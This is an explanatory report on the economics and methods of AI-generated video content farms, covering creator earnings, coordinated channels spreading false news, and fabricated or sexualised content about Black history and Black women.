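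Garilao's account is a useful check on the outside estimates. His videos had nearly 500 million views, which would have earned more than $1 million at $2.125 per 1,000 views. But he draws his characters with ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Even if he had earned $9,000 every month from then until the interview in August 2025, he would have made about $300,000, or 60 cents per 1,000 views. His real rate must have been well below that.

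Jiaru Tang and three colleagues spent time with makers of viral AI videos in China between 2023 and 2025 and published their ethnography in *AI & Society*. According to *Behind “AI slop”* (2026), a summary from Australia's ADM+S Centre, some creators reported earning A$2,700 to A$7,000 a month, and a typical creator could produce more than 50 videos a week. If the creators with those earnings made about 50 videos a week, each video brought in roughly A$12 to A$32. These figures are again self-reported, and people who had tried the business and given up were probably harder to find.

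Estimates based on views leave out some income, such as commissions and the sale of channels. FlowingData's *Business of making AI slop videos* quotes a Washington Post report about a creator in Arizona who went viral with an AI video of a kangaroo at an airport and said he made $15,000 in commissions in three months. *Chameleon Channels* (Cuevas, Horta Ribeiro and Christin, 2025) followed a marketplace for second-hand social media accounts, where sales passed $1 million in six months. One channel for sale there had 1.19 million subscribers and posted mostly AI-made videos of entertaining facts. It later became a political news channel.

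The Post also spoke to a man who makes fake street interviews. He earns about $5,000 a month through TikTok's creator programme, according to the story as quoted in Slashdot's *Making Cash Off 'AI Slop'*. *Foreign influencer operations* (2026), a study of how TikTok shapes American views of China, uses a TikTok rate of $0.50 to $1.00 per 1,000 views, taken from journalists' accounts. At that rate, he would need 5 to 10 million views a month.

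| Who | Income | Evidence | Income per 1,000 views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandar Apna Dost (YouTube) | $4.25 million a year | Outside estimate from view counts (Kapwing) | $2.13, assumed |
| Adavia Davis (YouTube) | About $700,000 a year before costs | Payout records and screenshots (Roytburg) | About $0.96 |
| Mark Garilao (YouTube) | $9,000 in his best month | His own statement (MPR News) | Under $0.60 |
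| AI video makers in China | A$2,700–7,000 a month for some | Their own statements to researchers (ADM+S Centre) | Unknown |
| Maker of fake street interviews (TikTok) | About $5,000 a month | His own statement (Slashdot) | Unknown |

### Channels that earn nothing

Journalists and researchers mostly meet people whose videos succeeded. YouTube's partner programme has a little over 3 million creators, while Eggleston and colleagues found at least 106 million channels in archived web pages up to the end of 2023. If each creator has one channel, fewer than 3% of channels can earn advertising money. The share is still only about 4% if we count just the 68 million channels that Social Blade tracks, according to Cuevas and colleagues.

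Most of the other channels never tried to earn anything. They include abandoned accounts and accounts with a single holiday video, so the failure rate among channels that do try must be lower than 97%. Neither count separates AI-made channels from the rest.

Few people publicise failed AI channels, but Daniel Rusnok, a software engineer, did so in December 2026. *How to Build a Faceless YouTube Channel* (Karo and Daniel, 2026) describes how he let AI run a channel called Left No Trace for three and a half weeks. The AI picked the subjects, wrote the scripts and made the videos, and nobody watched them before they were published. The 42 Shorts got 1,609 views in total, about 38 each, and earned nothing. At that rate, Rusnok would have needed about 260,000 Shorts to reach the 10 million views in 90 days that YouTube currently requires for a channel to join its Partner Programme through Shorts.

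Rusnok's other channel, Bohemia Chronicles, serves the kind of small audience that mass-market media neglect. It tells Czech history in videos of under a minute, and he approved a storyboard for each one. It began in July 2026, its most popular video had 745 views, and it too has earned nothing. Rusnok sells video-making software, so he had an incentive to report better numbers, which makes his report of no earnings credible. Still, three and a half weeks is a short trial, and two channels by one beginner are too few to establish a failure rate.

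The best evidence on how ordinary AI videos perform comes from *Scale over Preference* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which uses a platform's own records from the local-life section of a Chinese video app with more than 400 million daily users. Four of the paper's ten authors work for Kuaishou, a Chinese video company. The study compared 2,497 creators who had just begun using the app's AI tools with similar creators who had not. The AI users typically posted about four more videos over two months but drew about the same total number of views. The share of viewings that passed the app's minimum length was 7.6 percentage points lower for AI videos than for comparable human-made videos.

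Shi and colleagues found that as the supply of AI videos rose on the app they studied, a larger share of the new ones got ten views or fewer. The app's recommendation system was showing each new AI video to fewer people, so makers who doubled their output could not expect to double their views. The researchers measured views, not income, and counted only videos made with the app's own tools as AI. But where pay depends on views, their result means that income per video falls as more people make AI videos.

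A few accounts take most of what is left. *Foreign influencer operations* gives a rough idea of how unequal the split can be, although it covers influencers who promote China and may not use AI. Among accounts eligible for TikTok payments, the researchers estimated that the top one earned between $62,000 and $125,000 a month. Only a tenth earned more than $10,000 a month, even at the higher assumed rate.

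### What a thousand views are worth

Creators with the same number of views can earn very different amounts, depending on the subject, the length of the video and where the viewers live. AIR Media-Tech's *YouTube RPM calculator 2026* uses data from 300 channels. The median channel in education and science earned $10.22 per 1,000 views, compared with $5.69 for transport, $2.98 for lifestyle and roughly 34 cents for children's videos. The subject alone is a poor guide to earnings, since the middle half of the education channels ranged from $2.31 to $19.50. AIR Media-Tech, which serves creators, chose the channels, and they do not represent YouTube as a whole.

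The education figure is probably high largely because the videos are long. According to AIR Media-Tech, advertisers in this subject pay $9.50 to $12 per 1,000 advertisements, of which creators keep 55%. To earn $10.22 per 1,000 views from advertising alone, a channel would have to show an average of about 1.5 to 2 advertisements per view, which is much easier in long videos. Shopify reports that long videos in the United States earn an average of $10.81 per 1,000 views, at least 135 times its figure for Shorts.

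Published rates may be unreliable even when they agree. OutlierKit's *YouTube RPM Benchmarks by Niche*, from a company that sells YouTube data, warns that the rate in any such calculation is assumed, not measured. Its example multiplies $22 per 1,000 views, a high-end rate for finance videos, by 2,666 views, the median in a small sample. The video earns $59, a dollar less than Davis's cheapest documentary costs to make.

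Estimates of the earnings gap between countries differ more. The marketing firm upGrowth estimates that advertisers may pay 40 to 50 times as much for a view in Australia as for one in India. Kim's *YouTube CPM Rates by Niche 2026* estimates that American audiences bring in 5 to 15 times as much as Indian ones. Both can be right only if an Australian view is worth at least two and a half times an American one, which seems unlikely. Both sources agree that Indian views earn less, and creators act on such differences. Tang and Wikström's *‘Side job, self-employed, high-paid’* (2024) describes Chinese creators who turn to viewers overseas and repost translated videos.

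For a small audience, these differences in rates can affect earnings more than audience size does. The hypothetical niche of 1,000,000 monthly views earned creators $3,000 at $3 per 1,000. At the education median, the same views earn $10,220, enough to pay for 170 videos at Davis's $60 each. As Shorts at 8 cents per 1,000, they earn $80, enough for one video. So 100,000 American views of long Black history documentaries could earn as much as nearly 13 million views of Shorts. Higher rates help historians who make these documentaries, but they also make the subject more attractive to people who would generate them with AI.

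Emigrants can bring in most of a channel's income even when they account for a small share of its views. Suppose an Indian news channel gets 200,000 monthly views from emigrants in the United States at $5 per 1,000, and 800,000 from India at 50 cents. The emigrants bring in $1,000 and the viewers in India $400, so a fifth of the views brings in about 70% of the income. A maker who wants to earn the most will therefore choose stories that worry emigrants over stories that matter to viewers in India.

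Advertisers can also target a small audience directly. According to Search Engine Journal, when an advertiser targets five or fewer channels on Shorts, those creators can receive 45% of the revenue from its advertisements on top of their share of the pool. A firm that ships parcels to Lagos might well pay for that, but it would have to choose the channel by name, which favours channels with a reputation.

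### A small share of a very large total

These sums are a small fraction of what YouTube pays out. YouTube says it paid creators, artists and media companies more than $100 billion from 2022 to 2025, or about $25 billion a year. Kapwing's $117 million is roughly half a percent of that. The period is a little uncertain, because PPC Land noticed that in April 2026 YouTube had described the same $100 billion as covering the time since 2021. Over five years, the average would be $20 billion a year and the AI channels' share about 0.6%.

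The comparison is rough and could err in either direction. YouTube's total includes record companies and broadcasters, so independent creators received less than $25 billion a year. Kapwing's total probably overstates what its 278 channels earned, but it leaves out every AI channel too small for a national top 100 and all income from TikTok and Facebook.

AI channels that no ranking includes may well matter more than the famous ones. In August 2026, YouTube reported more than 200 billion views of Shorts a day. At that rate, Shorts get more views in eight hours than Kapwing's 278 channels had ever collected. Yet AI videos made up a fifth of what Kapwing's new account saw. Either YouTube shows new accounts an unusual amount of AI material, or most of it comes from thousands of unranked channels, and probably both are true.

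Half a percent of YouTube's payments would also be a much larger share of the payments within one small subject. At $5 each, 600 videos would use up the hypothetical niche's $3,000 a month. One team making twenty unchecked videos a day, the pace Zou and Xu describe, would produce that many in a month.

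## How do AI content farms work, and how do they choose their subjects?

A team that makes twenty videos a day needs twenty ideas a day, so most content farms choose subjects that are already drawing views and drop them when the views stop. The people who run the farms don't need to be interested in the subjects, and some hardly know what is in their own videos.

### From a trending topic to a finished video

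A man in Pakistan used to run a Facebook page called Britain Today, where he posted videos hostile to British Muslims for 192,000 followers. One was a convincing fake of Prime Minister Keir Starmer giving a speech in Islamic dress. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *The devout Muslim making a living from Islamophobic AI slop* (2026) reports that the man is a Muslim who also runs pages of Quran verses. He told the reporters that his English was too poor to understand the posts. They doubted that he could have missed what the pictures showed, but he didn't need to understand English to do the work.

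He had learned it from paid lessons and YouTube tutorials, and sent the reporters one of the tutorials. In it, a creator asks Google's chatbot Gemini for trending news and finds a summary of the latest on the war between the United States and Iran. The creator pastes the text into the video editor CapCut, which makes a video from it, and has ChatGPT draw the thumbnail. The creator can do all of this without checking the story or even reading it.

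Viewers choose what to click largely by title and thumbnail, so operators reuse the ones that get clicks. On 5 March 2026, a YouTube channel called Canada Pressroom posted a video headed "JUST IN" about 2,000 new jobs in Toronto building GlobalEye, a military surveillance aircraft. Channels called NewsQuake and EconoJourney posted videos with nearly the same title over the next two days.

In *The Infinite Slop Machine*, Neylan, Nazari and colleagues (2026) studied 29 channels of this kind, which published more than 7,300 videos between March and December 2025. Someone opened five of the channels on the same day in June and released their first videos two days later. Most of the videos seem to come from InVideo, a service that generates videos automatically, and many still show its logo. Neylan and colleagues think the operators probably entered a prompt several times and posted each slightly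 different result. Posting one story on several channels gives it more chances to catch on, and the business survives if YouTube closes one of them.

When a subject fails, the operator can stop posting or switch the channel to a new subject. *Hate for profit* (2025), by ISD, a research institute that studies extremism, mentions a Facebook page for a Mexican church that suddenly switched to AI-made posts against migrants. Whether the page had a new owner or the same one, the owner kept its existing followers.

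### Twenty-six channels that changed subject together

The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), part of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, described a larger operation in March 2026. Its report, *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views*, covers 26 channels in Russian and English with nearly 2 million subscribers in total. Most use synthetic voices, and five show an AI-generated newsreader behind a desk. At least one channel left the language model's remarks in its video descriptions, including suggestions for further edits.

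In January 2026, one of these channels, Expert News, carried a video falsely reporting that a Russian attack had completely destroyed the port of Mykolaiv in Ukraine. Many of the other videos summarised real news, such as the negotiations over the war, in the same tone and with the same production. DFRLab sees this as a tactic to win viewers' trust with accurate reports so that they believe the false ones.

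Carelessness could produce the same mixture. DFRLab's earlier investigation, *AI-generated news channels spread election fraud and separatist narratives in Canada*, found 17 videos casting doubt on the 2025 vote in Vancouver South, a district that no longer had that name by the election. The lab suggested that the AI might have invented the incident while writing the script. An operator who checks nothing will publish accidental inventions along with deliberate ones, and outsiders can rarely tell them apart.

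In the summer and autumn of 2025, several of the 26 channels focused on Armenia and Azerbaijan, two neighbours in the Caucasus with a long history of conflict. They then turned in parallel to the war in Ukraine, and by winter they had dropped Armenia and Azerbaijan. More recently, some moved to unrest in Iran and its tensions with the United States. Eight channels also stopped posting at the same time and later resumed together.

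DFRLab says the changes of subject are consistent with testing which stories get the strongest response. The channels dropped regions in unison, which editors of separate outlets would not do, so the pattern is good evidence that one operator, or a few working together, ran them. It is weaker evidence of deliberate testing, because all these regions were in the news, which ordinary editors follow too, and nobody outside has seen the operators' viewing figures.

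The total of more than 1.8 billion views counts every view since each channel was created, including any from before it became a farm. The oldest account dates from 2007, and DFRLab suspects that the operators turned older accounts into farms in 2025. One channel has more than a billion views, so if it is one of the older accounts, much of the total may have nothing to do with AI or the war.

DFRLab saw advertisements on the videos but could not establish whether any of the channels belonged to the YouTube Partner Program. YouTube also runs advertisements on non-members' videos, so their presence doesn't prove membership. The smallest channel had 13 subscribers and cannot have qualified, while the largest had over a million, far more than the program requires. YouTube therefore earned money from at least some of these videos, and the operators probably did too.

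### Why cheap failures favour many subjects

Jumping between subjects makes sense when a failed video costs almost nothing. Suppose an operator whose channel already earns advertising money makes five videos on each of twenty subjects to find the only one that will catch on. Each video on that subject gets 100,000 views, worth $300 at $3 per 1,000 views, and the other 95 videos earn nothing.

| Cost of one video (illustrative) | Cost of the test | Income from the test | Result | Profit on each later video |
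|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $500 | $1,500 | +$1,000 | $295 |
| $60 | $6,000 | $1,500 | −$4,500 | $240 |
| $2,000 | $200,000 | $1,500 | −$198,500 | −$1,700 |

If each video costs $5, the operator recovers the cost of testing subjects before the test is over. At $60 a video, the operator needs another 19 videos on the winning subject to recover the loss. At $2,000, nobody would run the test, so a historian who spends that much on a video has to choose a subject by judgement and hope to build a loyal audience for it.

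A successful subject also loses value when a court trial ends or when rivals copy the idea, as scores of them did with Adavia Davis's sleep documentaries. Operators therefore have a reason to keep testing new subjects even while one is making money.

The YouTube channel Pak Gov Update began with clumsy videos about public pensions in Pakistan. Pensioners there are a niche audience with a real need for information, but the most popular of these videos got only 18,000 views. According to Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, the channel's operator then switched to the trial of the American musician Sean "Diddy" Combs. One video, with an invented quotation from the rapper Jay-Z on its thumbnail, drew 113,000 views. Indicator found 26 channels that mixed false claims and AI material about Combs. Together they got nearly 70 million views from roughly 900 videos in a year,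 or about 78,000 views per video.

Operators choose audiences much as they choose subjects. ISD, working with the Bureau, traced 128 Facebook pages and groups to a network in Sri Lanka. They had 1.6 million followers and members and mostly attacked immigration to Britain. In training videos, the man behind the network showed how to pick a target audience and find trending stories with ChatGPT, and said that political subjects had the best chance of spreading fast. On the day of a large anti-migrant rally in London, he asked the people running his "UK pages" to report their reach. He told the Bureau that he targeted old people because they "don't like immigrants", according to DeSmog's *Sri Lankan ‘Grifters’ Pumping Out AI ‘Energy Policy Rage Bait’* (2026). DeSmog found Sri Lankan pages using the same approach on British energy policy.

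The operator makes money from a niche audience by finding people who share an identity and a grievance, and supplying stories that fit both. Other farms do this with stories about slavery and Black history.

### Invented trials and hired faces

AI-made court and police videos on YouTube grew out of the popularity of real courtroom and body-camera footage. Indicator found 24 channels, with over 1.7 billion views, that posted only or mainly such videos. Typical videos showed made-up hearings or arrests, designed to enrage viewers or win their sympathy. Others showed an AI-generated Jack Smith, the former special counsel who prosecuted Donald Trump, sitting at a desk and reciting a script for 10 to 15 minutes. Some operators mixed in real footage, which made the fakes harder to spot, and some mislabelled AI material as "Auto-dubbed".

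Indicator counted more carefully than DFRLab did. It left out a channel with over 800 million views because the channel's operator had only recently turned to AI court stories. Including all the channel's views would have raised Indicator's total by almost half.

Another group of videos depicts Democratic-run American states and cities as collapsing. *The AI 'news' accounts hyping a blue-state dystopia* (Tani, 2026), a Semafor investigation, examines one that falsely claimed the bank Wells Fargo was leaving California for Florida with $16 billion. Its maker had combined a report of a branch closing in Iowa with one about a large new office in South Florida, and the video had nearly 300,000 views. Trump posted two clips from another such channel that falsely claimed Walmart was closing hundreds of stores in California. Many of the accounts get few views and go quiet soon after they open, as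 one would expect when a failed account costs its owner little.

Other operators serve the opposite political side. Semafor also described a YouTube channel of invented stories in which Jasmine Crockett, a Democratic member of Congress, gets two Supreme Court justices arrested and ends a Republican colleague's career.

Some farms use human presenters instead of synthetic ones. *Paid actors, AI writing* (Tani, 2026) traced a network of YouTube channels on which middle-aged men in short sleeves and other apparently ordinary Americans criticised Democratic politicians to camera. They were actors reading near-identical scripts that seemed to come from a language model. Seven channels used the phrase "here's the part that should stop you cold." The network had more than 45 million views and 90,000 comments, mostly, apparently, from real people.

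Tani linked the network to Caleb Chan, a young financial YouTuber whose company Virelox promised clients quick popularity through hired "ghost creators". An internal dashboard tracked the channels and their audience figures under the label "anti-Dem". On one channel, 80% of viewers were over 55 and 85% were American. Chan had written on X that he lost 95% of his channels in January but that no single problem would bring the business down.

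An advertisement from one of his companies offered African American men $26 a video to read news commentary on camera. That is low pay for a presenter whom Black viewers may see as one of their own.

Other operators used human hosts before Virelox. In 2020, DFRLab and the technology site CNET found voice actors reading scripts taken from fringe political websites, according to Global News' *‘Spam’ videos use actors to spread fake Canadian political, western separatism content*. Actors appeared on several Canadian channels in August 2025, a month after YouTube tightened its rules on mass-produced videos. The researchers who worked with Tani believe that operators now use real faces to escape YouTube's AI labels. Some viewers like the faces too, and one wrote under a Canadian video that seeing a face "feels less clickbaity".

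| Subject | Channels | Views | What the total covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War and diplomacy, in Russian and English | 26 | Over 1.8 billion | Everything the channels ever published | DFRLab |
| Court and police stories | 24 | Over 1.7 billion | Whole channels, without one recent convert | Indicator |
| The Combs trial | 26 | Nearly 70 million | About 900 videos over a year | Indicator |
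| Democratic politicians, with actors | About a dozen | Over 45 million | Views since spring 2026 | Tani |
| Canadian politics | 42 | Over 5 million | Views before YouTube removed the videos | DFRLab |

The two largest totals partly reflect this difference in counting, and neither describes an average farm.

### The trade in tools, lessons and accounts

Few operators work out their methods alone. When a reporter for the technology site 404 Media tried the business in March 2024, an industry was already selling tools and services to newcomers. 404 Media's *Inside the World of TikTok Spammers and the AI Tools* lists templates, stock clips, voice software, cheap video editors in poorer countries, and services that created TikTok accounts or helped their owners cash out. Buyers mostly used these to recycle other people's work, for example by placing celebrity clips beside Minecraft footage or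 having a synthetic voice read Reddit stories.

Content farms on Facebook posted AI-generated still images. 404 Media's *Where Facebook's AI Slop Comes From*, from August 2024, opens with an Indian YouTuber, Gyan Abhishek, giving a lesson in Hindi. He points to an AI image of a starving old man covered in insects and says that Indian viewers are emotional and will share it. He then recommends a page of houses shaped like animals, because its visitors are mainly American and worth more to advertisers. People also sold such lessons through Telegram, and Gizmodo's *Facebook’s Twisted Incentives Created Its AI Slop Era* notes guides on Fiverr and Gumroad. The farms relied mostly on posting many images. Some posts earned a few cents, but a picture of a train made of leaves earned $431.

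Much of that is now out of date. Facebook has merged its bonuses into the Content Monetization scheme, and TikTok has renamed the test programme that the spammers were exploiting. A farm can now produce a half-hour narrated video or an AI newsreader about as easily as it produced a still image in 2024. The prompt lists that people sold on Telegram have lost much of their value, since a chatbot will suggest the subject and write both the script and the prompts.

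People still pay for these lessons. Media Matters, an American group that monitors conservative media, found makers of AI conspiracy videos selling weekly calls and video ideas to paying members. The Sri Lankan operator ran an "online academy". The Pakistani operator told the Bureau that he paid for his lessons and now teaches others for free. This teaching helps explain why unconnected farms produce such similar videos. It also means that similar titles and tools alone cannot prove that one operator runs a group of channels. Shared branding and simultaneous pauses, as in the DFRLab case, are much better evidence.

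Newcomers can also get around the entry requirements by buying accounts that already meet them. In August 2025, Indicator reported on a Brazilian marketplace for TikTok accounts that already earned money. Buyers skip the slowest part of testing, which is waiting for enough followers to get paid.

### Telling a business from a propaganda campaign

In April 2026, *Slopaganda* (Ross, Steel and colleagues, 2026) described 20 YouTube channels, with nearly 40 million views, that urged Alberta to leave Canada. The researchers called the network a "potential covert influence operation" but could not establish its country of origin or purpose (The Tyee, 2026). Ross told CP24 (2026) that the network's videos had 10 to 12 times as much content in favour of joining the United States as genuine Albertan channels did.

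The Canadian broadcaster CBC then found three people in the Netherlands linked to the accounts that had hired the channels' actors. Two of the three had taken the same course on making money from faceless channels, according to CBC's report as quoted in Pixel Envy's *Dutch YouTubers Behind Alberta Separatist Videos, Finds CBC News*. One of the hosts was a voice actor from Calgary. A CBC reporter told BTPM (2026), a public broadcaster in western New York, that the actor had recorded a separatist script as an audition and heard nothing back, but that the recording went up on YouTube anyway.

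Money was probably the motive, although attending a course does not rule out others. The case shows how little we can infer about people from the extreme messages they produce. Aengus Bridgman, one of the researchers who found the channels, explained in The Star's *AI 'slopaganda' polluting Canada separatism conversation* (2026) that polarising subjects such as Albertan separatism are lucrative. Someone who cares only about views will therefore end up making extreme videos.

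A message that changes with the audience suggests a commercial motive, because propagandists have little reason to argue for the other side and may go on publishing a message that few people watch. *Facebook's News Slop Economy* (Lavigne, Desblancs-Patel and colleagues, 2026) traced 340 Facebook pages, largely run from Vietnam, whose operators reused one story template for politicians of opposing parties. The operators earned their money from advertisements on fake news websites to which the pages sent readers. Of 5,894 posts checked on Canadian news, 54% were false or unsupported. The Sri Lankan pages also carried an occasional post in favour of immigration. One bearded actor spent months denouncing Trump on a channel whose views were falling. A few weeks after that channel went quiet, he was denouncing Democrats on another, which Virelox says it did not run.

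Production methods are a poor guide to whether a content farm's operators want money or political influence. Shadow Play, an earlier pro-China campaign, also used AI avatars and ran at least 30 YouTube channels with about 120 million views, The Conversation reported. Those channels promoted a consistent view of China, while the 29 channels that Neylan and colleagues studied had no clear political line. Many of the 29 channels' video titles flattered the Philippines, but the videos made no coherent argument. Neylan and colleagues could not tell whether the operators wanted money or influence. They suggest that the operators may be building an audience before introducing a political message, but they have no evidence that one is coming.

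Operators' claims about themselves are not much help either. Chan first told Semafor that Virelox was an independent publisher with no political clients. After YouTube closed 20 channels, he presented himself as a man exposing "hypocritical socialists", according to Semafor's *YouTube cracks down on ‘ghost creators’* (2026). Either account could be true, or he may have adopted the second because it sounds more respectable than producing spam.

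A farm can also do political work for a fee. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes firms that political campaigns hire to spread hundreds of nearly identical posts through little-known creators, hoping one will go viral. In spring 2026, a woman posted dozens of videos supporting Tom Steyer in California's primary. Weeks later, on a different account, she complained about the cost of living "here in Michigan". She may have had no more interest in either state than the man in Pakistan had in British politics, but somebody with a political aim was probably paying her. Contracts and payment records would show who paid, but neither the firms nor the platforms normally publish them.

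## What has AI-made content done to Black history and other identity-based media?

Operators who follow trends will use a community's history for as long as it draws views. Some of their videos are for the community itself, such as invented tales of resistance for people who want to learn Black history, and these can mislead the community about its own past. Others use Black people, real or invented, to entertain or arouse viewers who mostly aren't Black. These videos mainly affect how other people see the community, and its members may come across them late or not at all.

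### An avenger who never lived

Sherronda J. Brown, editor-in-chief of Scalawag, a magazine about the American South, saw a viral video set in Charleston, South Carolina, in which a "Grim Reaper" buries nine slaveholders alive. Brown, who loves horror and stories of Black resistance, looked for more and found another viral video, about a man named Solomon Fairfax who spent four years in the 1850s taking revenge on slaveholders and was also called the Grim Reaper. Each video had more than a million views. Brown found no trace of Fairfax before September 2025. The story seems to come from Liturgy of Fear, a YouTube channel that posts almost only AI-generated stories about American slavery.

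Nat Turner's 1831 revolt in Virginia led to newspaper reports, trial records and a printed confession within months. A man who killed slaveholders for four years would almost certainly have left some record too, so finding none is evidence that he never lived, though not proof.

The channel's other titles follow the same plot. In one, a man called Lazarus burns nine masters alive in North Carolina. In another, the seven-foot Big Jacob crushes nine windpipes, and in a third, an albino man skins nine overseers in Georgia. The repeated number nine suggests that a person or a language model kept reusing a title that had worked. Brown names four more channels with similar material: Blood Mountain, Legacy of Fear, Legacy of Chains and The Slave's Revenge.

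Brown's main complaint is that few people know the real history that these stories resemble.

| Story on Liturgy of Fear | Documented history that Brown compares with it |
|---|---|
| A lone avenger kills nine or more slaveholders | Hundreds of insurrections in Herbert Aptheker's *American Negro Slave Revolts*; women who planned resistance and revenge in Nikki M. Taylor's *Brooding Over Bloody Revenge* |
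| 300 enslaved people vanish on Christmas Day and leave only broken chains | "Slave stampedes", in which large groups escaped together, sometimes armed |
| Women at an auction bid for the most beautiful men | White women who bought and exploited enslaved people, in Stephanie Jones-Rogers's *They Were Her Property* |
| Daniel King, an enslaved genius, predicts deaths | Thomas Fuller, the "Virginia Calculator" of the 1700s; Eugene Hoskins, who astonished people in the early 1900s with his knowledge of dates and train times |

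The true stories are interesting. Visitors once asked Fuller, who was enslaved in Virginia, how many seconds a man had lived at the age of 70 years, 17 days and 12 hours. He took about a minute and a half to answer 2,210,500,800. When one visitor got a smaller number, Fuller pointed out that the visitor had forgotten the leap years.

A farm could make a video about Fuller for the same few dollars, but inventing a man is quicker because no one has to check the details, and the invented story can include nine murders. The makers also get facts wrong about famous people. One video claims to reveal what Harriet Tubman did in years when she supposedly vanished from the record. It uses an AI-generated picture that looks nothing like her, although several verified photographs exist.

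Presenting the stories as true also attracts viewers. In 2025 a journalist interviewed the man behind True Crime Case Files, a YouTube channel of about 150 invented murder cases, one of which had 2 million views. He said few people would watch unless he labelled the cases as true, according to Alternative Considerations of Jonestown & Peoples Temple's *Jonestown Tragedy Deluged in AI Slop*.

Brown's comparison doesn't show that the invented stories took viewers away from the real ones. Someone who watched the Fairfax video might otherwise have watched a cooking video, and very few viewers would have read Aptheker. The more direct harm is that people who wanted this history got a made-up story, and many of those who commented believed it and passed it on.

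### Slavery as sexual fantasy

Liturgy of Fear at least makes the enslaved person the hero. In August 2026, a BBC News Brasil investigation found YouTube channels that turned slavery in Brazil into romance and sexual fantasy. Blanes (2026) reports at least 150 of these channels in *IA transforma escravidão em fantasia sexual para gerar cliques e dinheiro* ("AI turns slavery into sexual fantasy to generate clicks and money"), an article in the Brazilian magazine VEJA. The videos romanticised both violence and relationships between masters and the people they enslaved.

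OECD's *AI-Generated Videos Sexualizing Slavery in Brazil Spark Outrage and Harm* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, adds that the pictures were highly realistic, the videos earned money, and people watched them millions of times in several languages. Software wrote the entry from news coverage, so it is not independent evidence. The range of languages suggests that the makers weren't relying on Brazilian viewers, let alone Black Brazilian ones.

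At an illustrative rate of $1 to $3 per 1,000 views, every 10 million views would earn the makers $10,000 to $30,000. Split evenly among 150 channels, that would be $67 to $200 each, less than one month's minimum wage in Brazil. The real split was surely uneven, and one person may run many channels.

Sums this small are worthwhile only to someone who spends almost nothing on each video. They also mean that the harm a video does has little to do with what it earns. YouTube's share of the advertising revenue on those 10 million views would be roughly $8,000 to $25,000, which is negligible for a company that pays out more than $20 billion a year. YouTube therefore has almost no financial reason to keep such channels or to search for them.

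### Celebrity news in borrowed slang

Content farms were taking over Black celebrity news before they could generate whole videos. In January 2024 NBC News reviewed 12 YouTube accounts that used AI-generated and manipulated images to make up stories about dozens of Black celebrities, including Denzel Washington and Sean "Diddy" Combs. Mathes (2024) summarised the findings for Media Matters in *AI-generated fake and manipulated content about Black celebrities is spreading on YouTube*. Thumbnails showed the stars in lewd situations or overcome with emotion. The stories usually added invented details to a real scandal, so viewers who had heard the true part would think there was fresh news.

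The median account had 21 million total views. Half of the 12 accounts had at least that many, so the group had at least 126 million. At $1 to $3 per 1,000 views, the median account would have earned $21,000 to $63,000 over its lifetime if every view earned money. NBC chose the accounts because they were doing this, so the sample doesn't show how common such channels were. But the subject kept its appeal, as the later rush of fakes about the Combs trial showed.

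Angelica Nwandu, founder of the Black entertainment news outlet The Shade Room, told NBC that a page would post a fake AI picture of the singer Rihanna crying because her partner, A$AP Rocky, was going to jail. The Shade Room's followers would then ask why it wasn't covering the story. An honest outlet in this position can spend time on a denial that earns little, or stay silent and seem to be hiding something.

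Nwandu gives two reasons people believed the pages. One is that they "use the jargon of the culture, the slang of the culture." The other is a long-standing distrust of mainstream media, which leads Black audiences to rely on Black media instead. Outlets such as hers earned their audiences' trust over years, and an outsider can exploit it by copying how they write. The people running the 12 accounts may or may not have been outsiders, since a Black gossip writer could have done the same thing for the same money.

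### Black women who do not exist

A later type of account invents the person as well as the story. On 2 February 2026, student researcher Angel Nulani emailed Riddance, a newsletter that investigates AI-generated media. She had found 40 social media accounts built around AI-generated Black women, according to Reletter's directory entry for *Riddance*, which includes the opening of the newsletter's report. Riddance called the report *AI Blackface*, after the old stage practice in which white performers painted their faces to mock Black people.

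The joint investigation that followed identified over 100 accounts in 34 countries, according to the summary in Digital Humanities Now's *Editors' Choice* (2026). All the accounts depicted Black women sexually, using only AI-generated material. The average of about three accounts per country makes a single operator unlikely. The pattern looks more like people in many places following the same method, as they do in the trade in lessons and tools.

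The BBC worked with Riddance's researchers and also reported the story. Atlanta Black Star's *Investigation Exposes AI Scammers Hijacking Real Women’s Bodies And Creating Black ‘Caricatures’* (2026) reports that roughly 60 accounts promoted links to websites that sold sexually explicit AI material. Page names included "noir" and "ebony", and some profiles had comments such as "loves white men". Most of the accounts were on Instagram, and a third of those also had TikTok profiles with the same characters. The totals of 40, 60 and over 100 don't conflict, because Nulani's count came before the joint search and the 60 are only the accounts with links to paid sites.

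Some makers also took real women's work. One account put an AI-generated Black woman's face on the body of Riya Ulan, a model in Malaysia whose original video was not sexual. According to AfroTech, the altered version got more than 35 million views on TikTok and 173 million on Instagram, 47 times as many as the original. Ulan told the BBC she was angry, and worried that people believed what they saw.

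Other makers copied a type of person rather than a particular video. Glamour UK found an account called Nia Noir that had a million followers and resembled two TikTok influencers, Tatiana Kaer and Janice Nichole. One of its videos had more than 160 million views before TikTok removed it. The cybersecurity expert Sarah Armstrong-Smith suggested to Glamour that such figures look enough like a real person to benefit from her appeal but artificial enough to avoid a legal claim. Black Enterprise, reporting on the same investigation, said the makers often work without the knowledge or permission of the women they imitate.

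This business can make money without revenue sharing. Indicator found half a dozen synthetic influencers who gained Instagram followers by posting fake photographs with celebrities. Together they had about a million followers. One of them, @ayannasoblack, had a picture with more than 3.2 million likes. All but one of the accounts had a profile on Fanvue, a subscription site that allows AI-generated characters and explicit pictures.

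For these makers, a free video is an advertisement for something they sell elsewhere. If one in 100,000 of the 208 million views of Ulan's altered video had led to a $10 subscription, it would have brought in $20,800 before the subscription site took its share. At the rates Shopify gives for YouTube Shorts, the same views would earn between about $2,100 and $16,600. Makers could keep most of this subscription income even if a platform stopped paying for AI videos.

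TikTok banned more than 20 of the accounts, and Meta, which owns Instagram, removed those that Glamour had found to break Meta's rules. Tati Kapaya, who founded the group Creators on Creators, told Glamour that Black women already earn less and get less exposure than other creators, and that the AI accounts make this worse.

AI-generated Black women also appear in political videos. In November 2025, when a US government shutdown cut off food benefits, TikTok videos showed Black women bragging about selling their food stamps. *AI Accounts Are Inventing Fake Black History and Teaching It to Millions* (Greene, 2026) describes one woman who said she sold $2,000 of benefits a month for as much as $1,500. The maximum for a family of eight was then less than $1,800. People had made the videos with Sora, an OpenAI app, and Fox News covered them as real before issuing a correction.

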